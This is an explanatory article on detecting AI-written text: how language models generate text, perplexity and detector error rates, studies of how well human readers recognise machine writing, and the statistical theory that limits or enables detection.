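# Detecting AI-written text that human readers cannot tell from human writing, and what detection says about quality

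## What it means to detect machine-written text

Detecting machine-written text means judging from a passage's words alone whether a person or a language model produced it. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and its competitors, generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled more than five million web pages for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* and estimated that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022.

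Software can often tell machine-written text from human writing even when readers cannot, because the two differ statistically in ways that readers do not notice. These differences might be flaws that readers would care about if they could see them, or they might be trivial.

### How a language model produces text

A model works with tokens, each a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000 entries. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, gives an example: after the words "The study found that", a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", with thousands of other tokens sharing most of the rest. The program picks one token, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities for the longer text, and carries on until it picks a special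 token that marks the end. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities along the way:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The model learns these probabilities during pretraining, when developers train it on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. At each position the model predicts the next token, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) classes this stage as distribution estimation, because the model is trained to match the patterns of the text in the collection, including its errors.

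The model supplies only probabilities, and a separate rule, called the decoding method, uses them to choose each token. The simplest method always takes the most probable token, which makes the output fully predictable and, as Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2020) point out in *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text*, often generic and repetitive. If tokens are instead sampled exactly in proportion to their probabilities, the passage tends to drift off topic, because each odd token is very unlikely but there are so many that one is occasionally chosen. Developers therefore usually favour the more probable tokens when sampling, either by sharpening the probabilities or by truncation, which excludes the least likely tokens. So the text that people see is usually not a faithful sample of what the model learned about human writing, even before any further training.

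Language models usually receive further training after pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, simply continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard example: given the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with more questions about capitals, while a model trained on instructions answers "Paris". Developers first train the base model on examples of requests with good responses. They then use preference training, in which human raters compare answers to the same request, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer a rater would prefer, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to favour answers that score highly. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting distribution, but the aim of training still changes from estimating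 how people write to producing text that raters like.

Answers that raters prefer can still be false. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, reviews the experiment that made preference training famous. Raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, a base model more than a hundred times larger. But on tasks where the model had to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT still added information that was not in the text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Preference training had helped a good deal, but it had not made the answers reliable.

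### Log-likelihood and perplexity

A language model can also score text that it did not write. Given a finished passage, it computes the probability of each token based on the ones before it. The passage's log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability of the whole passage. Researchers usually average this per token, because any long text is very improbable as a whole. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes, *War and Peace* would have a far lower raw likelihood than *The Little Prince*, however well the model predicted it.

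Perplexity is the same quantity on a more readable scale. Take the average log-likelihood, flip its sign and undo the logarithm:

$$\text{perplexity}=2^{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\log_2 P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}$$

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits, an average of 1.5 bits per token. The perplexity is $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.83, so the predictions were roughly as uncertain as a choice among 2.83 equally likely options at every step. If the writer chooses a stranger word, so that one of the 1/4s becomes 1/64, that token contributes 6 bits instead of 2, the average rises to 2.5 bits, and the perplexity doubles to about 5.66.

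One surprising word in four therefore raises perplexity a lot. In a 400-token passage, the same substitution would add only 0.01 bits to the average and raise perplexity by less than 1%. So for texts of ordinary length, perplexity depends on word choice throughout the text, and a single surprising word barely changes it.

Low perplexity means predictable text, which is a clue to machine authorship because decoding favours probable tokens. But people write predictable prose too. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61.3% of these human-written essays as machine-written, and the essays that all seven flagged had markedly lower perplexity. Those detectors are now old, and Schnell also cites a later team that built detectors specifically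 for graduate admission test essays and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. But a writer with a narrow vocabulary and a model with a cautious decoding rule can still get similar scores.

### Detectors and their errors

A detector is a procedure that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written. Some detectors compute the score from a language model's probabilities, while others are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. To turn the score into a decision, someone must set a threshold and treat every text that scores above it as machine-written. A score given as a percentage is not necessarily a probability. Schnell notes that "98% AI-generated" might be a rescaled score, a rank within some reference collection, or an estimate of the share of machine-like sentences.

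Once a threshold is set, a detector's false positive rate is the share of human texts it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of machine texts it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which *Glimpse* (2024) explains as the chance that a random machine text gets a higher score than a random human text. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the scores separate the two kinds of text perfectly.

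AUROC can make a detector look better than it is in practice, because it covers thresholds that nobody would use. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one detector had an AUROC of 0.89 on one task but caught fewer than 20% of machine-written texts when the threshold held false positives to 1%.

A false positive rate of 1% or less matters because, when most texts are human, even a small error rate on them can produce wrong flags that outnumber the correct ones. Schnell gives an example of 10,000 essays, of which 1% are machine-written. A detector that catches 95% of machine essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones will flag 95 of the 100 machine essays, but also 495 of the 9,900 human essays, so only 16% of its flags are right. If half the essays were machine-written, 95% of the same detector's flags would be right. The table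 shows the effect of lowering the false positive rate while keeping the 1% share and the 95% catch rate.

| False positive rate | Machine essays flagged (of 100) | Human essays flagged (of 9,900) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 10 | 91% |

Even at a 1% false positive rate, a flagged essay in this population is no more likely to be machine-written than human-written. The table also makes detection look better than it normally would be, since a stricter threshold usually catches fewer machine essays. At the same false positive rate, the detector with the AUROC of 0.89 would flag at most 20 machine essays, along with the same 99 human ones.

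A false positive rate measured on one collection of human text may not hold for another. Visokay and colleagues set the threshold of an open detector made by Pangram so that it flagged 1% of human text in standard test collections. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when almost nothing online was machine-written. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The false flags clustered within particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered the detector more than the prose did. Very low rates are still achievable. In a sample of 20,100 of these old pages, the open detector flagged 1,593 and Pangram's commercial detector flagged 2. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also tests two detectors on essays from before ChatGPT, and reports very low false positive rates when only outright "AI" verdicts count. For one of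 them, GPTZero, the rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and less confident verdicts counted too.

All of these rates depend on each text having a correct label, but much real writing has no obvious one, such as an essay that a person drafts and a model polishes. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested this case with Binoculars, a perplexity-based detector, at a 1% false positive rate. Binoculars flagged 93.5% of the texts that models had generated and 15.1% of the human texts that models had rewritten. Whether the other 85% of the rewritten texts count as misses depends on whether the detector's user cares who supplied the ideas or who supplied the words.

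### Three claims about machine text

When someone says that machine text has reached human level, they may mean any of the following:

- Indistinguishability: a given judge, human or software, cannot tell machine text from human text better than by guessing.
- Identical distributions: the model produces every possible text with the same probability as people do.
- Quality parity: the machine text is as good as human text by some stated standard.

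The strongest result would be for human and machine text to have identical distributions. As Schnell explains, no detector could then beat a coin toss (the total variation distance between the distributions would be zero). The two sources would also be equal in quality, at least by any standard based only on the request and the text, since both would produce each text equally often.

A judge's failure to tell machine text from human text does not show that the two match, because the judge may be weak. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) defines indistinguishability relative to a limited judge. It argues that sufficiently good next-token training yields text that no recurrent neural network (a type of sequence-processing program) of bounded size can distinguish from the training data over a window of fixed length. A larger network might still succeed. Machine text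 can also be as good as human text without matching it. For example, a model that never misspells a word differs detectably from people who do, but few readers would call that a defect.

Researchers have often measured a model's quality by how human its text seems. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) examined this practice. Untrained online workers identified the source of stories, news articles and recipes correctly 49.9% of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-3, about the same as guessing. In a sample of their explanations, the workers commented on form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as on content. Their judgments are therefore little evidence of whether the recipes would work, and Clark and colleagues recommended testing how useful a text is instead of how human it seems.

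Machine translation offers a cleaner case. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the quality scores of human and machine translations, and reported that their system had reached it. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators whether the human or machine version from the same release better expressed the meaning of the Chinese original. On single sentences, the translators chose the human version in 86 of 189 decisions, which showed no significant preference either way. On whole documents, they chose it in 104 of 178, a modest but significant lead. In one article, the machine had translated the name of an app in three different ways, an inconsistency that can't be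 seen when each sentence is judged alone. That system is long obsolete, but a finding of "no difference" still depends on who is judging and how much of the text they see.

Text can reach parity with human writing by one standard and not by another, so the standard matters as much as the judge. *MAUVE* (2021) asked raters separately which of two continuations was more interesting and which was more likely to be human, and warned them that the answers could differ. Türkoğlu describes a case where further training raised a model's scores for conversation, as rated by GPT-4, but barely changed its score on a knowledge test. The following sections examine how far each of the three claims can hold without the others.

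## How well people recognise machine-written text

Most people do little better than guessing when they judge whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. A few people who regularly use language models for writing are almost always right. Studies of both groups usually report accuracy, the share of texts that readers attribute correctly. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50% when human and machine texts are equally common.

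### Ordinary readers

Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, collected 9,164 judgments from 214 participants on 500 texts in ten genres, half of them written by humans, and kept 7,943 judgments after quality checks. Participants were right about 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and leaned slightly towards answering "human". They did better on structured, factual formats than on complex genres, and their accuracy also depended on which model had produced the text. Practice barely helped, with a learning effect of 0.1 to 0.2%. Two automatic detectors reached 88% accuracy on the same collection.

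Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) conclude in *Can Humans Tell?* that people cannot tell machine-written news from human-written news. They collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants through JudgeGPT, a website where people read news fragments and rate each one on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The average ratings of human and machine fragments differed by a reported 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Fragments from each of the six models had average ratings close to the middle of the scale.

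Their data support a weaker conclusion, because about 98% of the fragments were machine-written. If the judgments followed the same split, only about 46 concerned human writing, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 0.3 standard deviations in either direction. A true difference of that size would correspond to an accuracy of about 56%, so the study could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart. A non-significant difference is also not evidence of equality, which researchers can show only by deciding in advance how small a difference would be negligible and then showing that their data exclude anything larger. The published counts are also hard to reconcile, because the paper's minimum of five fragments per participant implies more than 5,000 judgments. The models tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral) all date from 2024 or earlier.

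*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices. Of 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above 50%. One came from 576 readers of Hungarian narratives, who were right 66% of the time. The other came from a small experiment on chat conversations, where participants warned that their partner might be a chatbot reached 85% accuracy and those not warned reached 52%. This suggests that tests may overstate how often people notice machine text without being told to look for it.

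The count of two out of 24 understates what some readers can do. Ramos calculated each confidence interval from the number of raters, not the number of texts each one judged. This is reasonable for estimating how people in general perform, since readers differ a lot, but a study with very few raters then can't count as above chance whatever they score. For instance, two people who assess applications to a physical therapy programme identified machine-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With only two raters, even a perfect score has an interval from 34% to 100%.

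People still performed poorly in several larger studies in the review. In one, 151 online consumers correctly identified the source of restaurant reviews 53.2% of the time, and in another, 60 trainee teachers did so for student essays 49.9% of the time.

### Cues that mislead readers

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) found evidence for two explanations of why readers fail to recognise machine text. The text may contain nothing they could notice, or they may look for the wrong things. In six experiments, 4,600 participants judged self-descriptions of the kind people write for job applications, dating sites and holiday rentals. Accuracy in the three main experiments was between 50% and 52%, and neither payment for correct answers nor immediate feedback raised it much. Yet participants agreed with one another more often than chance would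 predict, so they must have relied on some of the same wrong cues.

To find these cues, Jakesch and colleagues compared the features that made readers suspect a machine with those actually associated with machine authorship. Some cues were valid. When a profile was repetitive, the odds that readers would call it machine-written were 8% higher, and the odds that it really was machine-written were 47% higher. But readers were also slightly more likely to suspect a machine when a profile had grammatical problems, long words or rare word pairs, all of which were more common in human profiles. They took first-person language and mentions of family as signs of a human, although these were about equally common in human and machine profiles.

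A separate group of 1,300 workers noted whether the same profiles were nonsensical, ungrammatical or repetitive, without having to guess who wrote them. A simple rule based only on the "nonsensical" and "repetitive" labels identified the source with 58.8% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for readers who judged the source directly. So the readers had useful evidence but cancelled it out with bad assumptions. The evidence was also weak, since even readers who used those two cues perfectly would have been wrong about 40% of the time.

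Clark and colleagues found similar confusion a year earlier. Their participants cited formality, spelling errors and clarity as evidence of human authorship in some explanations and of machine authorship in others. Accuracy was 57.9% on texts from GPT-2 but fell to chance on GPT-3, while the share of confident answers stayed about the same. The team then tried three short forms of training: written instructions, practice on explained examples, and practice on human and machine texts side by side. Practice on explained examples gave the best accuracy, 55%, but the gain was not significant within any single genre.

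Longer practice with feedback can improve accuracy more. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words. Both passages in a pair continued the same text, one written by the original author and the other by GPT-4o. Participants who were told the right answer after every pair averaged 65.1% correct over 17 pairs, while those who learned their results only at the end averaged 55.4%.

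Participants who received no feedback were least accurate when they were most confident, scoring below 50% at the top of the confidence scale. Many of their errors seem to have come from a belief that people write more readably than machines. Their odds of answering correctly were nearly eight times higher when they found the human passage easier to read than the machine's. With feedback, the odds were only 3.4 times higher, as participants relied less on readability.

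It is unclear why feedback worked here when it had failed for Jakesch and colleagues. One possible reason is that their models were customised to write profiles, while GPT-4o is a general-purpose assistant whose preference training may have given its writing more consistent patterns for readers to learn.

Motivation also affects how well people recognise machine-written text. In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) had university students play a game in which a passage began as human writing and usually switched to machine text. Players saw one sentence at a time and tried to identify the first machine-written one. They were right 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and some players did much better than others. Students who received a detailed guide and earned course credit based on their score improved over time, but students who got credit just for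 taking part did not.

As a check, Dugan and colleagues included some rounds in which the passage switched to an unrelated news article. These switches should have been easy to spot, but players averaged only 2.75 points out of 5, compared with 2.08 over the whole study. Some apparent failures to recognise machine text are therefore probably due to careless reading.

### Readers who use language models for writing

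The main evidence that people can recognise machine text comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers hired freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of fewer than 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles, at similar lengths. For each article, the readers decided whether a person or a model had written it, rated their confidence, marked the passages that had influenced them, and explained their decision in a paragraph. The researchers did not tell them which answers were wrong.

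Nine readers judged the first batch of 60 articles, half written by people and half by GPT-4o. Four of the readers either did not use language models or did not use them for writing. They flagged 56.7% of the machine articles and about 52% of the human ones as machine-written, which is close to guessing. Their average confidence was still 4.03 out of 5. The other five often used language models for tasks such as editing and copywriting, and they flagged 92.7% of the machine articles and only 3.3% of the human ones. Both groups did the same task and had to explain every answer, so careful reading alone can't account for the gap.

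The five frequent users then judged four more batches, bringing the total to 300 articles. Russell and colleagues took the majority verdict on each article, and it was wrong only once, when the majority took an article by OpenAI's o1-pro for human. In two of the batches, the machine articles had been altered to make them harder to detect, and the majority was right about all of those. The table shows the share of machine articles that each reader caught in the three unaltered batches and, in brackets, the share of human articles wrongly flagged.

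| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% (3.3%) | 100% (0%) | 96.7% (6.7%) |
| 2 | 96.7% (0%) | 80.0% (30.0%) | 90.0% (10.0%) |
| 3 | 86.7% (6.7%) | 100% (0%) | 16.7% (0%) |
| 4 | 90.0% (6.7%) | 96.7% (13.3%) | 100% (0%) |
| 5 | 93.3% (0%) | 93.3% (6.7%) | 93.3% (0%) |
| Majority | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 96.7% (0%) |

Individual readers were much less reliable than the majority vote. Reader 2 wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch, and Reader 3 missed most of the o1-pro articles. Voting helps because the readers mostly made different mistakes. If five readers each miss 7% of machine articles independently, at least three will miss the same article only about 0.3% of the time. The readers' explanations support this, since one concentrated on how natural the quotations sounded, another on the article's flow, and another on people's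 names.

The frequent users named many different cues. The table lists the six most common kinds and how often each came up in their explanations, including explanations for wrong verdicts.

| Kind of cue | Share of explanations | What suggested a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words such as "testament", "crucial" and "vibrant" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not only ... but also", and lists of exactly three things |
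| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | No errors at all, and little variety in punctuation |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe writing without surprises or humour |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Every speaker sounding formal, and much like the article itself |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation, or irrelevant detail |

Readers without this experience often considered the same features but drew the wrong conclusions. They treated any fancy word as suspicious, whereas the frequent users knew which words models overuse. They also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the opposite is true. Jakesch and colleagues had found a similar mistake in their participants. Finally, they attributed neutral prose to machines, which is a poor rule for journalism because human journalists often write neutrally too.

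The frequent users' cues had weaknesses too. When they wrongly flagged a human article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the author had used a word like "delve" or "crucial". Reader 3 took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, but o1-pro used both. Reader 2 relied heavily on words that AI models overuse, but had never used Claude, which overuses different words.

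Five people is also a very small sample. The first stood out in an initial group of five, and Russell and colleagues then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, all of whom did well. They probably didn't just find one gifted reader, but the skill could come from editing experience as much as from exposure to language models. The majority vote produced no false positives on 150 human articles, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. A 2% rate would mean almost 200 wrong accusations among the 9,900 human essays in Schnell's example.

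### What "people cannot tell" depends on

Whether people can recognise machine text depends on who the readers are, what kind of text they read, how much of it they read, and which model wrote it. The results above differ mainly because the studies differed on these points.

People who have experience with language models can still fail to recognise their writing. For *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 readers with a background in machine learning, all of whom had used language models and most of whom had doctorates. Those who had to guess the source of research abstracts were confident in their answers but could not reliably identify the ones written by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was not a leading one even when it came out. Abstracts are short and follow strict conventions, which leaves little room for a model's usual patterns to appear.

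*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) shows how much accuracy can depend on genre. Wang and colleagues tested 19 students and researchers in language technology, all familiar with machine text, on 16 collections in their native languages. Average accuracy was 87.6%. It was at or near 100% for Russian news and for answers on a Chinese question-and-answer site, but about 50% for Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. Wang and colleagues attribute the Wikipedia result to how common Wikipedia is in training data. The tweets were short and in dialect. The reader of the Gulf Arabic tweets recognised 81.3% of the human tweets but only 28.7% of the machine ones, so most tweets of both kinds were judged to be human.

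In the genres where readers did well, they noticed that human writers gave more names, figures, dates and places, and that human texts varied more in length, structure and tone. Machine texts were more generic and often lacked the cultural and religious detail that a native speaker would expect.

The 87.6% is partly due to the test format. Most tests showed a human text and a machine text side by side, which makes the choice easier than judging one text alone, as readers usually do in practice. Under the standard statistical model of such judgments, a reader who judges about 80% of single texts correctly should judge about 88% of pairs correctly. Many of the collections also had only one judge each, so differences between languages may partly be differences between readers.

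Ordinary readers also seem to find it hard to recognise machine-written poetry and fiction. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers identified the source of poems with 46.6% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing. *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes a study in which readers struggled to tell machine-written stories from human ones.

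Longer texts give readers more evidence, but only readers who know what to look for can use it. In one study that Ramos reviewed, 20 experienced surgeons read complete research manuscripts of about 2,500 words and identified the author correctly only 54% of the time. The frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study did far better with articles less than half as long.

More capable models are not always harder to recognise. Readers mistook GPT-3's text for human writing more often than GPT-2's, and Dugan and colleagues found that text from a larger version of GPT-2 was harder to recognise than text from a small one. But in a study by Wang and colleagues, an Italian reader judging news articles was right 88% of the time for a small model adapted to Italian, 99.7% for the much larger Llama 3 405B and 100% for GPT-4o. The same person judged all three sets and may have improved along the way,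 but the larger models' articles were still easy for this reader to recognise.

These studies tested models from before 2026, and there are few figures for current ones. The o1-pro articles give the best indication of how practised readers cope with a new model, since none of the five frequent users had seen that kind of model before. Four of them still recognised at least 90% of the articles as machine-written, while the fifth recognised 17%. Lancaster University's *Turing Text Edition* is now testing whether more capable models change people's accuracy or confidence after a short text conversation. Its pilot data from July 2026 cover human-AI and AI-AI conversations but none between two people, so they can't yet show how often people mistake each other for machines.

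## Why a statistical test can succeed where a reader fails

In Kalashnikova and colleagues' study, two detectors did far better than the human participants, so the texts contained evidence that the participants did not use. Some of this evidence was probably in differences too small to notice one at a time, such as a construction that a model uses slightly more often than people do. A program can add up hundreds of these differences, and statistical theory describes how much this can achieve.

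### The best possible test

Suppose people produce each possible text $s$ with probability $h(s)$, and a machine produces it with probability $m(s)$. The total variation distance (TV) between $h$ and $m$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set $A$ of texts. One such set is all texts that contain the word "delve".

$$\text{TV}=\max_A |m(A)-h(A)|=\frac{1}{2}\sum_s |m(s)-h(s)|$$

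If 30% of machine texts and 10% of human texts contained "delve", the total variation distance (TV) between machine and human text would be at least 0.2. It could be higher, because some other set of texts might show a larger difference. TV does not depend on whether a difference is good or bad, or on whether readers can see it.

A detector with a fixed threshold also defines a set of texts $A$, the ones it flags. The share of machine texts it catches minus its false positive rate is $m(A)-h(A)$, which cannot exceed TV. The detector reaches this maximum if it flags only the texts that the machine is more likely to produce than people are, and flags all of them. Flagging any other text would raise the false positive rate at least as much as the catch rate. This rule is a likelihood-ratio test, which flags a text $s$ if $m(s)/h(s)$ is above a threshold, in this case 1.

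The right threshold depends on the false positive rate one can accept. Suppose a university tolerates a rate of 1%. Each text $s$ it chooses to flag uses up $h(s)$ of this allowance and adds $m(s)$ to the catch rate, so it does best by starting with the texts that have the highest ratio $m(s)/h(s)$ and stopping when the allowance runs out. This is the idea behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 that *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) applies to machine text. At any given false positive rate, no detector or human reader that sees only the text can catch more machine text than this likelihood-ratio test.

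### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used TV to derive an upper limit on the AUROC of any detector:

$$\text{AUROC}\le \frac{1}{2}+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

The AUROC is the area under the curve of catch rate against false positive rate. The catch rate can't exceed the false positive rate plus TV, or 1, so the curve can't rise above a line that starts at height TV, rises with slope 1, and becomes flat when the false positive rate reaches $1-\text{TV}$. The area under the sloping part is $(1-\text{TV})^2/2+\text{TV}(1-\text{TV})$, and the area under the flat part is TV. Their sum is the bound on the AUROC.

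| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible catch rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

When the total variation distance between the distributions of human and machine text is 0.5, any detector that limits false positives to 1% misses at least 49% of machine texts.

### How weak cues add up

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the bound is too pessimistic in practice, because TV depends on how much text the detector sees. Human and machine writing may be close for single sentences but far apart for long texts, or for a collection of posts from one account. If a source produces $n$ sentences independently of one another, the distance between the two distributions of $n$-sentence texts is

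$$\text{TV}_n = 1-e^{-nC+o(n)}$$

Here $C$, the Chernoff information, measures how much single sentences differ, and $o(n)$ is a correction that becomes negligible compared with $n$. Unless the two distributions are identical, $C$ is positive and the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows.

Suppose that 50% of human sentences and 55% of machine sentences contain a comma. For a single sentence, this cue gives a total variation distance of only 0.05. The likelihood-ratio test adds $\ln(0.55/0.50)\approx 0.095$ to a text's score for each sentence with a comma and subtracts about 0.105 for each one without, so for texts of a given length it is equivalent to counting the sentences with commas. In texts of 100 sentences, the average count is 50 for people and 55 for the machine, but counts typically vary by about 5 from text to text, so the human and machine counts overlap a lot.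 In texts of 1,000 sentences, the averages are 500 and 550 and the typical variation is only about 16, so the counts overlap much less. The gap between the averages grows in proportion to the number of sentences, while the chance variation grows only with its square root.

| Independent sentences | TV | AUROC | Catch rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.76 | about 9% |
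| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.99 | about 80% |

An essay is much shorter than a thousand sentences, but a detector can use more than one cue. With ten independent cues of this strength, it would get about the same result from 100 sentences.

Chakraborty and colleagues' sample-size theorem generalises this example. If the TV for one sentence is $\delta$, then to reach an AUROC of $\varepsilon$ the best test needs a number of independent sentences of the order of

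$$n\approx\frac{1}{\delta^2}\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Halving the distance $\delta$ quadruples the text needed, but raising the AUROC from 0.9 to 0.99 only doubles it. To prove this, Chakraborty and colleagues take the set of sentences on which the two sources differ most, count how many of the text's $n$ sentences belong to it, and show that each kind of error is at most $e^{-n\delta^2/2}$. The proof also assumes that the best test always reaches Sadasivan and colleagues' bound, but it doesn't always. With one sentence, for example, the comma cue gives an AUROC of 0.525, below the bound of 0.549. Correcting this changes the constants in the theorem but not how the required length depends on $\delta$.

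The formula gives the amount of text needed in the worst case, and some cues require much less. Suppose a phrase appears in 5% of machine sentences and never in human ones. The TV for one sentence is again 0.05, but about 99% of machine texts with 90 sentences would contain the phrase. The overused words that Russell and colleagues' frequent users had learned to recognize are closer to this kind of cue, which may be why those readers did so well.

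A reader would find the comma cue almost impossible to use. To discover it, they would have to count commas in about 800 labelled sentences of each kind before the five-point difference exceeded two standard errors. They would also have to pick out commas from thousands of other features that might differ, and then keep count while reading. This explanation comes from arithmetic, not an experiment on readers, but it would account for why whole manuscripts helped the surgeons in Ramos's review so little.

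### When sentences depend on one another

Real sentences are not independent. An article about a hospital keeps mentioning doctors, and a writer who likes long sentences uses them throughout, so a later sentence often adds less new evidence than an earlier one. Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem covers texts made of separate blocks, such as topics, with dependence inside each block but not between blocks. If block $j$ has $c_j$ sentences and a dependence of strength $\rho_j$, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, the number of sentences needed is of the order of

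$$\frac{1}{\delta^2}\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}+\frac{R}{\delta}+\sqrt{\frac{R}{\delta^3}\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}},\qquad R=\sum_j (c_j-1)\rho_j$$

They conclude that detection is still possible whenever $\delta$ is above zero. But the proof works only if $R$ stays below $n\delta/2$, and $R$ also grows with the text, since a longer text contains more dependent sentences. For the comma cue, the average dependence per sentence would have to be below 0.025, which ordinary prose could easily exceed.

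Other results show that weak evidence can still add up in dependent text. Because a text's probability is a product of token probabilities, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is always a sum over tokens:

$$\ln\frac{m(x)}{h(x)}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{m(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}{h(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}$$

Dependence among the terms of this sum affects how fast it outgrows its chance variation. Without assuming independence, *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that as a model writes a longer text, the text's average surprise (its log-perplexity) converges to the average the model's own probabilities predict. A long text with a clearly different average is therefore very unlikely to come from that model, although a human text could match the average by chance. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) gives tests whose two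 error rates fall exponentially with length, and proves that no test can guarantee a faster decline in general.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, estimate how much extra text dependence requires. They consider detectors that average a score over tokens. Let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ be the average token scores of human and machine text, $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ their standard deviations, and $r$ the share of tokens that count as independent evidence. The detector then needs

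$$n=\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{z_{\text{fp}}\,\sigma_0+z_{\text{catch}}\,\sigma_1}{\mu_1-\mu_0}\right)^2$$

tokens, where the two $z$ values depend only on the desired false positive and catch rates. In their simulation, the averages differed by a quarter of a standard deviation. Catching 80% of machine texts at 1% false positives would then take about 160 independent tokens. With moderate dependence between neighbouring tokens, $r$ fell to 0.54 and the required length rose to 298 tokens. So in this case dependence nearly doubled the length but did not prevent detection.

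A machine text may also contain sentences that a person could just as easily have written, such as "Thank you for your letter". *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a share $\alpha$ of the sentences is like this, the main term in the sample-size theorem grows by a factor of $1/(1-\alpha)^2$. If half the sentences carry no evidence, the detector needs about four times as much text.

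### How far apart real human and machine texts are

Sadasivan and colleagues' bound is a serious obstacle only if TV is small, and neither of the 2023 papers establishes how large it is for real models. Nobody can compute it directly because there are far too many possible texts. Chakraborty and colleagues estimated that the best possible AUROC rises from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. But they compared only 500 human passages with 500 machine ones. Most six-word sequences would appear just once in such a sample, so even two sets of human passages would probably look very different by this measure.

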